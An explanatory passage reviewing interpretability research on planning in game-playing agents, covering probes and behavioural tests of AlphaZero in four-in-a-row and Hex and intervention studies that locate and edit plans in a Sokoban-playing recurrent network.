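In 2022, Zheng and colleagues studied AlphaZero agents that played four-in-a-row, the game van Opheusden and colleagues had used to study human planning. They compared how much the quality of an agent's values and move prior and the depth of its search contributed to its playing strength. The quality of the move prior contributed most. Van Opheusden and colleagues' model of human play has no move prior, so an analyst who fitted it to AlphaZero's choices would have had to attribute the prior's effects to something else, such as deeper search or different feature weights.

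Lin, Lake and Ma (2024), in *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, looked for the human model's features inside the network. Their eight best agents were on average 90 Elo points stronger than the best human player, which gives them an expected score of about 63% against that player. The researchers trained probes to detect two of the human model's features, three in a row and two in a row. They reported that the network represented three in a row but found no representation of two in a row. But a figure caption in the same paper describes the network as having learned both, so the negative result is uncertain.

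The researchers also gave AlphaZero 92 puzzles in which the player to move could force a win within five moves. Lin and colleagues reported a 45% failure rate at a conference in August 2024, but the abstract of a later workshop version of the paper gives 93%. If both versions used the same 92 puzzles, AlphaZero failed about 41 in one and 86 in the other, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The later abstract does not explain the change. The agents, the puzzles or the scoring may have differed, and without knowing which, we can't treat either figure as a reliable measure of how well AlphaZero plans.

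The same uncertainty affects the claim that human features helped. Adding a value function based on features such as two in a row improved accuracy on the puzzles by 13% in the earlier version and 15% in the later one. In the later version, AlphaZero's success rate rose from 7% to 22% if the 15% means percentage points, but only to about 8%, or roughly one more puzzle in 92, if it means a relative improvement. An improvement also doesn't prove that the network lacked these features, because it might have represented them but given them too little weight.

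More recent work supports the general point that an agent can win without playing perfectly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) examined the gap between strong and perfect play in games where a computer can calculate the best move, including Connect Four.

### What a search for human features can miss

Even if probes reliably failed to find two in a row in AlphaZero, the network might still recognise promising pairs of pieces. The human model has separate features for connected and unconnected pairs, but a network might instead represent any line of four squares that contains two of its own pieces and none of its opponent's. This would help it choose moves, but a probe for connected pairs would do badly because the network would treat connected and unconnected pairs alike.

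Lin and colleagues also tried a method that did not start from a list of features. They recorded AlphaZero's activations for 14,907 random positions and used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate them as sums of a few recurring patterns. Some of these patterns followed the board's rows, columns and diagonals. This method can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for, but the researchers still had to decide what each one meant, and they did not test whether changing a pattern altered AlphaZero's moves.

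Researchers have extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that are unfamiliar even to experts. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), grandmasters who were given puzzles based on such concepts called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", and found many of the positions very complicated. A list of features drawn from human chess books would probably have omitted some of these concepts.

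### Probes and behavioural tests in Hex

Lovering and colleagues used probes and behavioural tests on the same nine concepts from the board game Hex, all of them patterns that human players learn. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between their own two sides of the board. One pattern is the bridge, where two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other and connect the pieces.

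For each pattern, the researchers created 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered, and trained probes on each layer of an AlphaZero network. They also trained control probes on boards whose cells they had rearranged using a fixed random map. The rearranged boards contained the same information but no longer made sense as Hex positions. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of probe, called selectivity, estimates how much the network's learned representation of Hex contributed to the probes' accuracy.

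The behavioural tests used 100 boards per pattern. For the seven patterns that help a player connect pieces, the researchers arranged each board so that the agent would lose unless it played the right moves. The other two patterns involve cells that a player should leave empty, such as dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. To pass these tests, the agent had to leave those cells empty while playing out the game against itself.

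By the end of training, the agent used all seven connecting patterns to win, and probes could detect them. But the agent's performance on the behavioural tests began to improve before the probes' performance did. The researchers' explanation is that the search found the right moves first and the network learned the patterns later by imitating the search. An agent's choices can therefore depend on a feature that its network does not yet encode, because the search works out the consequences afresh each time. The evidence for this order is only suggestive, because it depends on how sensitive each test was to early learning.

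The methods also gave different impressions of ladders, in which one player repeatedly threatens to connect to an edge and the other has to keep blocking. The agent handled ladders correctly, so the probes' low selectivity was not a sign that it ignored them. Selectivity was low because the control probes also did well, perhaps because ladders occur along the edges and have few possible arrangements.

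The results for dead cells were harder to interpret. Even at the end of training, the agent made pointless moves in about 25% of the tests, and the probes were also less successful at detecting these patterns. The agent may have been unable to recognise a dead cell, or it may have recognised one and filled it anyway because the move did no harm. AlphaZero's training rewards only the result, so a quick win earns no more reward than a slow one. In one position where the agent had a certain win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations.

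This is why the researchers used boards on which a mistake would lose the game. When they removed that pressure, the agent passed fewer tests, even though it often still won by a longer route. The same problem could affect the four-in-a-row puzzles. An agent that blocked its opponent and won later would fail if the researchers required the quickest win, but pass if they accepted any win. If this requirement changed between the two versions, it could explain much of the difference between 45% and 93%, although there is no direct evidence that it did.

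Lovering and colleagues did not change the network's activations, so they could not show that the patterns their probes detected caused the agent's moves.

### Finding and changing plans in Sokoban

A later study of the puzzle game Sokoban did include interventions. The player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of recurrent network called DRC, which plays the game well without a built-in model of the environment or search procedure. It seemed to plan, partly because it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported an improvement of 4.7% from this extra time in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

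Such behaviour could have another cause, as the imitators of planning in the two-step task showed. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a DRC agent formed plans or only followed complicated learned rules. They guessed that a plan would include two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also be "never".

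The network processes the board as a grid, so the researchers could look for information about each square at the matching position in the network. They trained probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. A probe that received only the 32 activations for a single square predicted the agent's later movements far better than one that received the same square of the visible board. The predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

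When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, these routes became more accurate predictions of what it would do. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the agent appeared to abandon a route that would not work and find another.

To find out whether the routes affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues added a probe's own direction to the activations:

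g′ = g + w_k

Here g contains the activations for one square, and w_k contains the weights the probe uses for answer k, such as "left" or "never". Adding w_k to g raises the probe's score for that answer from w_k·g to w_k·g + ‖w_k‖², but it changes the agent's behaviour only if the network uses the direction w_k.

The researchers designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They added the "never" direction to squares on the short route and the appropriate movement direction to the first square of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random directions of similar size instead.

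| Layer changed | Walking route, probe direction | Walking route, random direction | Box route, probe direction | Box route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

An intervention needs a comparison because random directions often changed the walking route too. Their success rates varied widely from one direction to another, while the probe directions worked much more reliably. The researchers specified only the first step of the long route, but in the examples they examined, the probes showed the rest of it appearing in the agent's plan.

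The behavioural evidence showed that extra time helped the agent. The internal evidence showed what changed during that time and which routes the agent was considering before it moved. It also showed that altering those routes altered the agent's actions. This distinguished the agent from one that always follows a fixed rule, which might also have benefited from extra time, but for another reason. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from individual examples.

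### Reading the plans without probes

Taufeeque and colleagues later found a simpler description of the plans in a closely related DRC network. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid of activations covering the whole board. By inspecting the channels one at a time, the researchers identified 59 "path channels", which can be read without a trained probe. Many of these correspond to a single direction, so high activation at a square means that the agent or a box will move in that direction from there.

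To test these labels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

They then tried to change the agent's action by changing channels. Changing the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, slightly more than the 82.5% with probes. For the agent's own movements, the success rates were 53.2% with channels and 20.7% with probes. The researchers explain that the channels for the agent's movements matter only when it is not pushing a box, but the test included moves of both kinds. Averaging over all situations can therefore make a feature look less important than it is when the agent uses it.

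Knowing where the plans were stored also helped the researchers see how the network built them. Some of its weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. When a route meets an obstacle, other weights send a negative signal back along it, which removes the last few steps and allows another route to form. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but the researchers got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4. This is stronger evidence for their account than another successful prediction on ordinary levels would have been.

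### How the check depends on the analyst's concepts

Probes and interventions share some weaknesses with behavioural fitting, because the analyst usually has to decide what to look for. Bush and colleagues tested for two concepts that suited Sokoban. If they had found neither, the agent might still have been planning with something else, such as a representation of the whole board. Sokoban was also a favourable case, because the network's layout matched the board's. An analyst who suspects that a language model is planning has no similar correspondence to suggest where each part of the plan might be represented.

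A network may use a feature even if intervening on that feature has no effect. The network may store the same information in several places, so that changing one copy makes no difference, or the information may be so mixed with other information that it can't be removed separately. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared two models in which probes could detect spatial information. Changing a single direction had a specific effect on spatial performance in Chameleon-7B but not in BAGEL. Removing 16 directions at once from BAGEL did not isolate the spatial information either, because it also damaged performance on the control tasks.

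Large interventions can also mislead, because they may push the activations to values that never occur in normal use. The resulting behaviour may then reveal little about how the agent usually makes decisions. For this reason, Taufeeque and colleagues erased only what a channel had stored and let the network recompute the rest from the current position.

Even in this small and unusually well-understood network, researchers could not identify a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels. Erasing a group of 37 channels that included those 21 still reduced the agent's success by 10.5%, so some of what the 21 contain may affect its choices.
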